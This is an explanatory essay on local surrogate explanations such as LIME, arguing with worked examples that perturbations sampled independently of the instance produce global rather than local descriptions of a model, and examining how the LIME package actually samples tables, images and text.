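# Why uniform sampling of perturbations makes local post-hoc explanations describe global model behaviour

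## How a surrogate explains a single prediction

Some machine-learning models predict well but are too complicated for people to follow. A neural network may run one input through millions of multiplications, and a random forest may combine the votes of a thousand decision trees. People who rely on such a model often want to know why it gave a particular output. An analyst can address this by using only models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms. Alternatively, the analyst can use *post-hoc* explanation, which means training whatever model predicts best and then explaining it with a separate method.

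Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* separates model-specific post-hoc methods, which examine internal parts such as the neurons of a network, from *model-agnostic* ones, which change the inputs and record how the outputs change. A model-agnostic method treats the trained model f as a black box, so the analyst supplies an input x and sees only the output, a number f(x). For a classifier, this number is usually the probability of one class, such as "spam". Because the method uses only inputs and outputs, the analyst can replace a neural network with a random forest and still explain predictions in the same way.

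### Two questions about one model

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know how she differed from similar customers who got loans, while a regulator wants to know whether the model discriminates. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to argue that different people need different information from the same model. The applicant's question is *local* because it concerns the model's behaviour near one case, the *instance*, while the regulator's is *global* because it concerns behaviour over all applicants.

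The two questions can have different correct answers. Suppose the bank's model rejects everyone who earns less than 20,000 a year and scores everyone else purely on missed payments. Across all applicants, income matters a lot. A partial dependence plot, a standard global tool that shows the average prediction at each value of one feature, would change sharply at 20,000. Yet for an applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed four payments, earning a few thousand more or less would not change the prediction. Telling her that income is important would be true of the model, but it wouldn't help her and could mislead her into looking for a better-paid job.

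### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

A *surrogate* is a simple, readable model, such as a linear formula, a small tree or a set of rules, that an analyst fits to the outputs of f instead of to real-world outcomes. Its *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match those of f. Global surrogates, which imitate a model as a whole, are the older kind. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) described an algorithm that queries a neural network and grows a decision tree to imitate it. On four datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples.

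A surrogate simple enough to read cannot always match a complicated model f everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and *coverage*, the extent of the region in which the surrogate has to match f. A decision boundary that curves a lot over the whole space may be nearly straight within a small region, so a linear formula that fails globally can do well there. A *local surrogate* therefore aims to match f only near one instance. This makes it less general, and a surrogate that holds only in a tiny region around the instance may be accurate but of little use.

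### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known local surrogate method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited it by January 2025. In a small example from Molnar's chapter *LIME*, a deep decision tree classifies YouTube comments as spam or legitimate. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99.

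LIME starts with an *interpretable representation*, a simplified description of the instance in parts that people recognise. For text, the parts are words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. For an image, they are super-pixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. For a row in a table, they can be statements such as "age between 30 and 40". The black-box model may use far less readable inputs, such as the numerical codes that language software uses for words, but the surrogate uses only the simplified features. The spam comment has seven parts, counting the winking face, so its representation is a row of seven 1s.

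The next step is to generate *perturbations*, artificial inputs for querying the model. The *sampling distribution* is the probability distribution from which they come. A perturbation of the comment is the same comment with some words deleted at random, and a perturbation of a picture has some patches greyed out. LIME turns each perturbation into a form that f accepts, runs f on it and stores the output. It also gives each perturbation a weight, higher for those closer to the instance. Molnar's example uses a very plain weight, the share of words that survive:

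| Perturbed comment | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

LIME then fits a sparse linear model to the stored outputs, sparse meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. In the table the probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is absent, regardless of what else is missing. A formula that starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 for "channel!" matches all five rows exactly, and no formula built on a different single word does. The coefficients are the explanation LIME reports: "channel!" pushed this comment towards spam. (Molnar's own output gives the word a coefficient of 6.18 and the other words it lists for that comment zero. A difference between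 two probabilities cannot be that large, so the sign and the contrast with the zeros are about all a reader can take from it.)

For images, LIME displays the patches with the largest positive coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues tested these displays on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but the large shift is a reason to care whether such displays are accurate.

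### The objective behind the steps

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the instance and ξ(x) is its explanation. G is the family of candidate surrogates, such as all linear formulas over the interpretable features, and g is one of them. The function πₓ measures how close an input is to x. L measures unfaithfulness, which is how far the outputs of g are from those of f in the neighbourhood that πₓ defines. Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracketed expression smallest, so the explanation is the surrogate that best combines accuracy near x with simplicity.

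For linear surrogates they take L to be a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss is a sum over the perturbations, each of which has two forms. The full input z, such as a sentence, goes into f, and its simplified version z′, a row of 0s and 1s, goes into g. The surrogate, g(z′) = w · z′, adds up the coefficients in w for the parts that are present. For each perturbation, the loss squares the difference between the outputs of f and g and multiplies it by that perturbation's weight.

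The weight comes from a *weighting kernel*, a function that turns distance into weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, and σ is the *bandwidth*, which sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. If D is the straight-line distance between rows of 0s and 1s, as Knab and colleagues define it, then D² is the number of deleted words. With σ = 2, a comment missing one word has weight 0.78 and a comment missing three has 0.47, so both count substantially. With σ = 0.5, the weights are 0.018 and 0.000006, so the comment missing one word has about three thousand times the weight of the other. The untouched comment has weight 1 in either case.

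In the spam table, the weights did not affect the fit because one formula matched every row. When no simple formula matches every row, fitting reduces errors on perturbations with high weight, even if this increases errors on those with low weight.

In the linear case, the complexity term Ω(g) limits g to K features by being zero up to that number and infinite beyond it. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K features with the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on large coefficients drives many of them to exactly zero. They then refit those K by least squares. Most of the computing time goes on querying f. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took them under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about 10 minutes.

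### Local fidelity

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually cannot match f everywhere, but they hold that it is meaningful only if it matches f on inputs close to the instance, a property called *local fidelity*. They warn that features that are important globally may be unimportant locally, as with the loan applicant's income, and vice versa. A surrogate that was faithful everywhere would also be faithful near the instance, but for complex models they regard finding one that people can also read as an unsolved problem.

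In one medical example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language account of the method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) write that these symptoms may faithfully approximate the model for similar patients but probably do not represent its behaviour for all patients. To give a view of the whole model, they built a separate procedure that selects a varied set of instances and shows the explanation of each.

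Local fidelity has a definite value only for a chosen neighbourhood. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a surrogate's error as its average disagreement with the model over a specified distribution of inputs, and recommends also checking the instance itself. In one of its experiments, most of the sampled inputs lay farther from the instance, where the surrogate and model agreed more closely, so the average was good even though the match at the instance was worse.

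### Where locality can enter

Nothing in the word "surrogate" makes it local. An analyst has to build locality in, and there are three places to do it: the sampling distribution, the weights and the representation. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, a generalisation of LIME, write an objective in which all three appear:

minimise over v: E[ π(z′) · ℓ(f(z), g(z′)) ] + λR(v), with z′ drawn from P

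E is the average over the sampling distribution P. The weight is π, and ℓ is the gap between the model and the surrogate. The list v holds the surrogate's coefficients, and λR(v) is a penalty that keeps them small. The representation is the set of features that make up z′.

The sampling distribution determines which inputs the analyst runs through f. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat it as the choice that determines which neighbourhood counts as local. An experiment in *Understanding surrogate explanations* shows that changing this distribution can reverse the sign of a surrogate's coefficient. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a two-feature toy dataset, drew 2,000 points uniformly from a ball around one instance, and fitted an unweighted logistic regression to the network's outputs. For the same network and instance,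 the first feature's coefficient was positive with the largest ball and negative with smaller balls.

Descriptions of LIME differ somewhat on what its perturbations are for. Knab and colleagues write that the perturbations explore the local neighbourhood of the instance. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a chapter of a university course book, write that the perturbations should fill the feature space with new observations to better study the behaviour of the black box. These aims call for different sampling distributions.

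Weights take effect after the model has produced outputs for the samples. Some local surrogate methods don't use weights and rely entirely on sampling for locality. LIME does rely on weights. The illustration in the original paper shows samples both near the instance and far from it, and the kernel gives the far ones little weight. The kernel's bandwidth therefore largely determines what counts as "near", and software packages supply a default value for it.

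The representation is the least obvious of the three. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, a framework that splits surrogate methods into modules, give the example of a table with two numerical features and an instance at (4, 2). LIME cuts each feature into ranges and keeps only those that contain the instance, here "x₁ between 2 and 7" and "x₂ at least 0". The first coefficient then describes the effect of x₁ lying between 2 and 7 rather than outside that range. Sokol and colleagues count this as an implicit form of locality, since the explanation concerns only the ranges containing the instance. How local it is depends on the cuts. The range from 2 to 7 is narrow if x₁ runs from 0 to 1,000, but covers most of the space if x₁ runs from 1 to 8.

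## The argument that uniform samples produce a global description

An analyst can easily leave out all three sources of locality. She draws the perturbations evenly from the whole feature space, counts each of them equally and fits a linear formula to the raw features. What she gets is a surrogate for f as a whole, even if she only wanted to explain one instance. The argument runs as follows:

1. A surrogate fitted by squared error is the best approximation to f, among surrogates of its kind, on average over the sampling distribution.
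2. A uniform distribution over the whole feature space does not depend on the instance.
3. So, without weights or features that depend on the instance, the fitted surrogate is the same for every instance.
4. A description that is the same for every instance contains nothing particular to the neighbourhood of any one of them.

### Why the instance drops out

The claim about squared error comes from regression theory. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, ask what a linear regression estimates when the true relationship is not a straight line. Their answer is the linear formula with the smallest average squared distance from the true curve, where the average runs over the distribution of the inputs. For a surrogate, the true curve is f itself:

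β = argmin over b of E[(f(X) − b·X)²], with X drawn from P

Here P is the sampling distribution, and X is a perturbation with a constant 1 appended for the intercept. The fitted coefficients approach β as the number of perturbations grows. The right-hand side depends only on f and P. If P is uniform over the feature space, both are the same for every loan applicant, so β is too.

The argument does not require squared error. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) defines a local explanation as the surrogate with the smallest average loss over a stated distribution of perturbations around the instance. It allows any loss that is zero only when the surrogate and the model agree throughout. If neither the distribution nor the loss depends on the instance, the explanation doesn't either. A penalty on complexity doesn't change this, because a formula with five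 terms is equally complex wherever the instance lies. The argument has to exclude weighting by distance from the instance and features built from the instance, because either would make the explanation depend on it.

In practice, two applicants would get slightly different coefficients because the analyst draws fresh perturbations for each. Buja and colleagues show that when the true curve is nonlinear, random inputs make the slopes vary from sample to sample even if the outputs contain no noise. The analyst would see just as much variation if she explained the same applicant twice, so it has nothing to do with differences between the applicants.

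The shared coefficients may happen to be right for some applicants. But someone who has read one applicant's explanation learns nothing more from the next, and can't tell from the coefficients which applicants they fit.

### A parabola with the wrong sign

The simplest case has one feature. Let f(x) = x², with x anywhere between −1 and 2. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. For a uniform sample:

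- the mean of x is 0.5 and the mean of x² is 1
- the variance of x is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75
- the mean of x³ is 1.25, so the covariance is 1.25 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

The slope is therefore 0.75 / 0.75 = 1. The line must pass through the point of averages (0.5, 1), so the surrogate is g(x) = x + 0.5. Every instance gets this formula:

| Instance | Model's output | Model's slope | Surrogate's output | Surrogate's slope |
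|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At −0.5 the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign. Anyone who takes it as a local explanation will think that raising x raises the output, but moving x from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers the output from 0.25 to 0.16. At 0.5 the slope happens to be right, although the surrogate's output is off by 0.75. More perturbations won't help at −0.5. With 5,000 of them the standard error of the slope is only about 0.014, so the analyst would get a slope very close to 1 on every run.

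A uniform sample from any interval centred on the instance, x = −0.5, gives the true slope, −1. If x = −0.5 + u, where u is the offset from the instance, then f(x) = 0.25 − u + u². Each positive u in the interval has a matching negative one with the same u², so the squared term contributes nothing to the fitted slope. The linear term, −u, gives the slope of −1.

Buja and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain why the slope in the parabola example is 1. The regression slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining each pair of sampled points. Each pair is weighted by the square of the distance between its points, so pairs of distant points count more. A ninth of all pairs in the example have both points between −1 and 0, the third of the range around the instance. Because those points are close together, these pairs carry only 1/81 of the weight, a little over 1%,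 and the rest comes from pairs with at least one point outside that interval.

The gap in accuracy is just as large. Between −1 and 0, the global line has a mean squared error of 0.45, which is 81 times the error of about 0.0056 for the line fitted on that interval alone.

### Two features that cancel out

With two features, a global surrogate can capture none of the model's behaviour. Let f = x₁x₂, with both features between −1 and 1. For example, x₁ could be the dose of a drug, relative to the usual one, and x₂ a trait that determines whether a higher dose helps or harms the patient.

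The coefficient of x₁ depends on the average of x₁ × f, which is the average of x₁²x₂. Under uniform sampling, x₂ has mean zero and is independent of x₁, so this average is zero. The coefficient of x₂ and the intercept are zero for the same reason. The best linear surrogate is therefore g = 0, and a reader would conclude that neither feature matters.

The global coefficients of zero are correct only at the centre of the space. For a patient at (0.5, 0.8), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.08, and raising x₂ by 0.1 raises it by 0.05. A uniform sample from a small square centred on this patient gives matching coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5. For a patient at (0.5, −0.8), the coefficient of x₁ is −0.8. The global coefficients are zero because these positive and negative effects cancel when averaged over the whole space.

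An analyst who checked the overall fit would notice a problem here, because g = 0 explains none of the variation in f. The problem is easier to miss with the parabola. Its global line explains 62.5% of the variation, which might look respectable for such a simple formula, but the line's slope has the wrong sign for every x below zero.

### How dimension empties the neighbourhood

Someone might hope that a large uniform sample would include enough points near the instance to be useful. With one or two features it would. But suppose "near" means a box that spans 20% of the range of each feature and lies wholly inside the feature space. Every added feature multiplies the box's share of the space by 0.2:

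| Number of features | Share of the space inside the box | Expected samples in the box, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 200 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 40 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.0005 |

With ten features, the box holds about one ten-millionth of the space. The chance that any of 5,000 samples lands in it is about 1 in 1,950. If none does, the model's behaviour near the instance has no influence on the surrogate, because the analyst never queried the model there. Weighting can't help, because the box contains no samples to weight.

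Drawing more samples is also impractical. The analyst would need almost 10 million draws to expect one point near the instance. Fitting a formula with ten coefficients and an intercept requires at least 11 such points, or about 107 million draws, which would take up to 18 hours at the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported for a random forest.

The analyst could instead widen the box until it contains enough samples. For about 50 of the 5,000 samples to land in it, the box has to fill 1% of the ten-feature space, which means spanning 63% of each feature's range. I doubt many loan applicants would consider someone at the far end of that box similar to them.

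These figures assume continuous features. Uniform samples land near the instance more often when the features are yes-or-no. With ten such features there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so about five of 5,000 uniform samples would match the instance exactly.

### Range rather than shape

Uniform samples can be local if they are drawn from a small region. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, list three choices that an analyst makes when sampling: the type of distribution, such as uniform or normal; the centre; and the range. Their method draws uniformly from a small ball centred on the nearest point they can find where the model's decision changes. Poyiadzi and colleagues also drew uniformly from balls in the experiment where a coefficient changed sign. Every ball had the same type of distribution and the same centre, so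 the change in sign came from the radius.

Conversely, a sample can be global without being uniform. Suppose the analyst of the parabola replaces the uniform distribution with a normal one that has the same mean, 0.5. The slope of her fitted line is still 1, because for any symmetric distribution that slope is twice the mean. The normal distribution puts more points in the middle of the space, but like the uniform one, it doesn't depend on the instance being explained.

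Centring the sample on the instance was enough to correct the slope in both worked examples, whatever the sample's width. That result depends on the two functions used, and it fails for the bank's model from earlier, which has a cut-off at an income of 20,000. Suppose an applicant earns 60,000, and her missed payments give her a score of 0.3 at any income above the cut-off and 0 below it. If the analyst varies only her income, uniformly between 0 and 120,000, the sample is centred on the applicant but crosses the cut-off, and the fitted line adds about 0.02 to the score for each extra 10,000 of income. If the analyst samples between 50,000 and 70,000 instead, the slope is zero, which is correct.

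A sample that ignores the instance gives every applicant the same explanation. If the sample is centred on the instance but too wide, the explanations will differ between applicants, but each may still mostly describe the model's behaviour far from the instance. This second fault is harder to spot, because an analyst who sees the explanations vary may take that as a sign that they are local.

### When a global fit is also right locally

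Uniform sampling does not make a linear surrogate locally inaccurate if f is a straight line. Buja and colleagues prove that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true function is nonlinear. If f(x) = 3x + 2, every sample with at least two distinct points gives a slope of 3, so the global explanation is also the correct local one.

Few black-box models are exactly linear, so an analyst must decide how much curvature to tolerate. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) treats a perfectly specified model as an ideal and holds that in reality there are only degrees of misspecification. When f is a smooth function of one feature, the formula based on pairs bounds the error. The slope between two points is the average of f's slope between them, so the global slope must lie between f's smallest and largest slopes. If f's slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1, the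 global slope differs from the local slope by at most 0.2 at any instance. For the parabola, the slope runs from −2 to 4, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

This condition concerns slopes, and a surrogate can closely match a model's output without matching its slope. For example, if f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the linear surrogate g(x) = x is within 0.01 of f everywhere, but the slope of f varies between −9 and 11. Whether the surrogate's slope of 1 is wrong depends on the size of the change in x. It predicts the effect of a change of 0.5 very well, but may have the wrong sign for a change of 0.001.

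Buja and colleagues use the same parabola to show that the range of the inputs also matters. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the association has no single direction. If they are all positive, the association is positive, and if their mean is large compared with their spread, a line fits very well.

A surrogate that matched f everywhere would be right near the instance too, but fitting by squared error only secures a good average. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* writes out the difference by dividing the inputs into regions A₁, A₂ and so on:

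overall error = Σ (probability of Aₖ) × (average error within Aₖ)

A surrogate can fit badly in a low-probability region with little effect on the total error. Suppose its error is 0.01 in 99% of the space and 0.5 in the 1% around the instance. The total error is then about 0.015. In the ten-feature example, the box around the instance has a probability of about one ten-millionth. If f and the surrogate both output probabilities, the squared error at any point is at most 1, so the box can add at most about 0.0000001 to the total.

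This can happen even when the sample is centred on the instance. The sample was centred this way in the experiment from *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* mentioned earlier, and the mean squared disagreement was 0.054 overall and 0.109 close to the instance.

A local surrogate can also be inaccurate outside its neighbourhood. The line fitted to the parabola between −1 and 0 is very accurate there, but at x = 2 it gives about −2.2 when the true output is 4. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They measure the distance from f to a family of surrogates as the smallest worst-case error that any member achieves. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its error must be at least that large in some other neighbourhood. For the parabola on [−1, 2], every straight line is off by at least 1.125 somewhere. If f itself belongs to the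 family, this minimum error is zero, so the theorem imposes no limit. Otherwise, no explanation is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood it is for. The theorem is therefore an objection to leaving the neighbourhood unstated, rather than to global surrogates in particular.

A more sceptical position is that sampling is the lesser problem. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from all the functions that a reader thinks f might be. The prediction for an instance rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the functions that remain allow fewer patterns of predictions on randomly chosen inputs than those left by the prediction alone. They prove that the exact slope of f at the instance is not informative if the reader knows only that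 f is smooth, because a smooth function can bend arbitrarily sharply a short distance away. The slope does become informative with suitable limits on f's slope and curvature. They find a similar pattern for several other kinds of explanation, and conclude that the failures come from applying local explanations to arbitrarily complex models rather than from bad algorithms.

I think both points stand. A perfectly local sample would give the parabola's correct slope at −0.5, which is −1, while the global sample gives 1. But someone who knows only the local slope can't tell how far from −0.5 it holds. A global surrogate would be harmless if f were nearly linear, but a person with a black-box model usually doesn't know in advance whether it is.

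### Who made the argument

Statisticians knew the underlying mathematics long before anyone used it to explain neural networks. Buja and colleagues trace the point about slopes and input distributions to the econometrician Halbert White's work in 1980. They were concerned with scientific studies, where two teams can use the same variables and the same regression but get different slopes simply because they sampled different ranges. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that it is "perilous" to ignore the distribution of the inputs when the linear model is wrong.

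In 2018, Laugel and colleagues made a version of this argument about local surrogates. They distinguish features with a global influence, which affect predictions across the dataset, from those with a local influence, which matter only in small areas. In a decision tree, the features near the root are global and those used only near the leaves are local. Laugel and colleagues claim that sampling from the whole input space and then weighting by distance tends to hide the local features behind the global ones, and they illustrate this on a toy dataset shaped like two half-moons. This claim is stronger than the one above because it covers weighted samples, so it needs experimental evidence, whereas the unweighted case follows from the definitions.

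Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* that LIME tended to pick up global features when it sampled widely and local ones when it sampled narrowly. For one instance in their synthetic data, making the sampling distribution ten times narrower was enough to recover the locally important features. They saw the width as a setting that lets users explore either global or local structure, and advised users to choose it consciously.

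Sokol and colleagues concluded from this argument that anyone who samples a table's original features, rather than simplified ones, should sample as locally as possible. They also objected that Laugel and colleagues had tested LIME without dividing features into ranges, which removes one of its sources of locality. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, accept that LIME's default samples for tables resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, but say that the weights counterbalance this. Tan and colleagues argue instead that weights can't produce accurate local explanations when the samples are far away. In 2025, Knab and colleagues made "locality issue" one of the five categories in their survey of LIME's faults.

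These critics describe LIME's sampler differently. According to Laugel and colleagues, it draws from a normal distribution centred on the data as a whole, so the sampling distribution is the same for every instance and only the weights can make the explanation local. Zhang and colleagues describe a normal distribution centred on the instance, with a spread taken from the training data. In that case the samples do follow the instance, but they may not stay close enough to it for the explanation to be local.

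## How far the samples of existing tools reach

The conflicting descriptions of LIME's sampler matter because the argument's second premise requires a sampling distribution that does not depend on the instance. Anyone can check this premise against the code that Ribeiro and colleagues published as a free software package. Whether it holds depends on the type of data, because the package samples tables, images and text differently.

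### Tables with bins, the default

For a table, LIME by default cuts each numerical feature into four bins at its quartiles, the three values that split the training data into groups of about equal size. In a tutorial hosted on nbviewer, the developers justify the bins by saying that they make explanations more intuitive. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the package then builds a perturbation:

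1. For each feature separately, it picks one of the four bins at random, each with the same chance.
2. Within that bin, it draws a value from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off at the edges of the bin.

LIME combines the values for all the features into one artificial row and runs f on it, without using the instance in either step.

Other sources differ on the details of how LIME samples. In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's code for tables, the chance of picking a bin is the bin's share of the training data, which is close to a quarter unless many rows have identical values. Sokol and Flach write that LIME draws uniformly within a bin, whereas Sokol and colleagues describe a normal distribution clipped at the edges. The official LIME documentation supports the normal distribution, since it requires a mean and a standard deviation for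 the bins as well as a minimum and a maximum, and a uniform draw would need only the minimum and maximum.

The package's tests, in the copy of the official repository on uithub, list the bins for the iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers. For petal length, the boundaries are 1.60, 4.35 and 5.10 cm, and the four bins hold 44, 31, 41 and 34 flowers. When an analyst explains the prediction for a flower with a 1.4 cm petal, about 71% of the perturbations will have petal lengths from the three higher bins, which reach up to the dataset's maximum of 6.9 cm. The perturbations for a flower with a 6 cm petal will come from the same distribution.

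LIME draws each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between them. Long iris petals are also wide, but about one perturbation in 15 combines a petal length of at most 1.60 cm with a width above 1.80 cm. Such a petal is wider than it is long, and no flower in the dataset has one. Even a single feature can take unrealistic values, as about three in ten draws from the second petal-length bin fall between 1.9 and 3 cm, where the dataset has no flowers. The model's outputs for these unrealistic flowers influence the surrogate as much as any others with the same weight.

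LIME uses the instance only after sampling. It marks each sampled value 1 if it falls in the same bin as the instance's value and 0 if it doesn't, then gives more weight to perturbations with more 1s. Two flowers that share a bin on every feature will therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation.

Few perturbations share many bins with the instance. With ten features and four equally likely bins per feature, the average perturbation shares 2.5 bins. LIME always adds the instance itself to the sample. Apart from that, about two of the default 5,000 perturbations share eight or more bins, and the chance that any of them shares all ten is about 1 in 210.

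### Tables without bins

If an analyst switches the bins off, LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution. The critics disagree about where it is centred. Sokol and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues say it is centred on the instance, while Laugel and colleagues say it is centred on the middle of the data.

As of June 2026, the "latest" build of the LIME documentation lists an optional setting called `sample_around_instance`. LIME centres its samples on each feature's mean in the training data by default, and on the instance's value when the setting is on. The Hugging Face copy of the code does the same. Laugel and colleagues are therefore right about the default, and the other two descriptions fit the optional setting. The newest release of the package in June 2026 was Ribeiro's *lime 0.2.0.1*, which piwheels dates to 26 June 2020. An older version of the documentation has no such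 setting and describes only sampling based on the training means.

The package's introductory text may have added to the confusion by stating "We sample instances around X", where X is the instance being explained. *LIME and Sampling*, a chapter of the course book to which Gruber and Kopper contributed, says that LIME's sampling was originally meant to perturb the original data and stay close to it.

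The setting is also easy to misuse because it has an effect only when binning is off. Binning is on by default, so an analyst who changes only this setting gets the usual global sample, without any warning.

Even then, the sample is wide, because its spread is still the standard deviation of the feature across the whole training set. Suppose the bank's applicants earn 45,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 30,000. The table shows how many of the drawn incomes fall within 10,000 of an applicant's own:

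| Applicant's income | Centre at the training mean | Centre at the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 23% | 26% |
| 120,000 | 1.3% | 26% |

Moving the centre of the samples helps the unusual applicant a lot but the ordinary one hardly at all. After the move, about 9% of the draws for the applicant who earns 60,000 still fall below the bank's cut-off of 20,000, compared with 20% under the default. About 7% of the incomes drawn under the default are also negative, which can't happen with bins because they end at the lowest and highest training values.

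Centring the perturbations at the instance brings them only modestly closer to it with more features too. For d features, the root-mean-square distance between a perturbation and an instance, averaged over the training data, is √(2d) standard deviations under the default and √d with the centre at the instance. With ten features, these distances are 4.5 and 3.2 standard deviations.

One reason to sample widely is that, as Sokol and colleagues point out, an analyst can't fit a meaningful surrogate if the model gives every perturbation nearly the same output. They tried several samplers on the iris data, drawing 150 points around one flower each time, and found that some had difficulty reaching the nearest decision boundary when the flower was far from it. The developers' list of planned improvements includes better ways to sample around a data point in a table, such as conditional sampling,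 in which the values drawn for one feature depend on the others.

### Images

For a photograph, LIME flips a fair coin for each super-pixel to decide whether to keep or hide it. The resulting row of 1s and 0s is a *mask*. A hidden patch takes a *reference value*, which might be black or, by default in the package, the patch's own average colour. Tan and colleagues write the perturbed image as

z = x ⊙ z′ + r ⊙ (1 − z′)

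Here x is the photograph, r is the reference image, z′ is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies patch by patch. The perturbation has the photograph's patch where the mask is 1 and the reference image's patch where the mask is 0.

For a picture with only two patches, of brightness 0.8 and 0.4, and a black reference, LIME can produce four images: (0.8, 0.4), (0, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0). These are the corners of a rectangle, with the original picture at one corner and the reference at the opposite one. With more patches, the rectangle becomes a box in many dimensions, which Tan and colleagues call a hypercube. LIME samples only the corners, so it never produces a slightly dimmer picture such as (0.7, 0.4). It never produces a brighter one either, because every change moves towards the reference. Tan and colleagues call this sampling space non-local and biased, and they note that a different reference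 leads to a different explanation.

These samples depend on the instance because they all consist of patches from the photograph and its reference, but most are far from the photograph. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Tan and colleagues measured a typical distance of about 0.7 times the image's *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. This is about 70% of the distance from the photograph to a completely black picture.

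A short calculation gives almost the same number. If hidden patches turn black, the squared distance between the original and perturbed images is the sum of the squared pixel values in those patches. Uniform sampling hides each patch with probability ½, so the squared distance averages half the squared norm of the original image. The root-mean-square distance is therefore √½, or about 0.71, times the norm for any image.

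With the package's default reference, the distance in pixels should be much smaller, because a hidden patch keeps its average colour and loses only its detail. If the pixels in each patch typically vary by 20% around their average, the same calculation gives about 0.14 times the norm. The change may still be large for the model, since replacing a cat's face with flat patches of its average colours removes the features that identify a cat, even if the pixel values stay close.

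The number of hidden patches is a measure that doesn't depend on the reference. Tan and colleagues calculate that, with 20 patches, only about 2 in 100,000 random masks hide one patch or none. The LIME package draws 1,000 masks by default, so about 49 in 50 runs would include no such mask apart from the untouched photograph, which the package always adds.

Other tools' samples reach as far. KernelSHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, also fits a surrogate to the model's outputs for masked inputs. In Tan and colleagues' formulation, it samples masks uniformly, as LIME does, and differs from LIME only in its weights and in having no penalty on large coefficients.

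### Text

Sokol and colleagues describe the same on/off scheme for text and images, but the official LIME code treats the two differently. For text, it draws the number of words to remove uniformly, from one to all of them, and then picks that many words at random. Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of retained words at random in the original paper. By default, removing a word deletes every occurrence of it.

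On average, this also removes about half of the words, but it produces far more perturbations close to the instance than coin flips would. Consider a comment of 20 different words and a sample of 5,000:

| Words removed | Expected perturbations with LIME's text scheme | Expected perturbations with a fair coin per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.1 |
| 5 or fewer | 1,250 | about 103 |
| 10 | 250 | about 881 |
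| 20 | 250 | 0.005 |

The analyst thus gets about 250 direct tests of removing a single word, or roughly 12 for each word, and about 250 copies of an empty comment. The share of perturbations that lack only one word falls in inverse proportion to the length of the text, to 1% for 100 words. With coin flips, that share would be practically zero.

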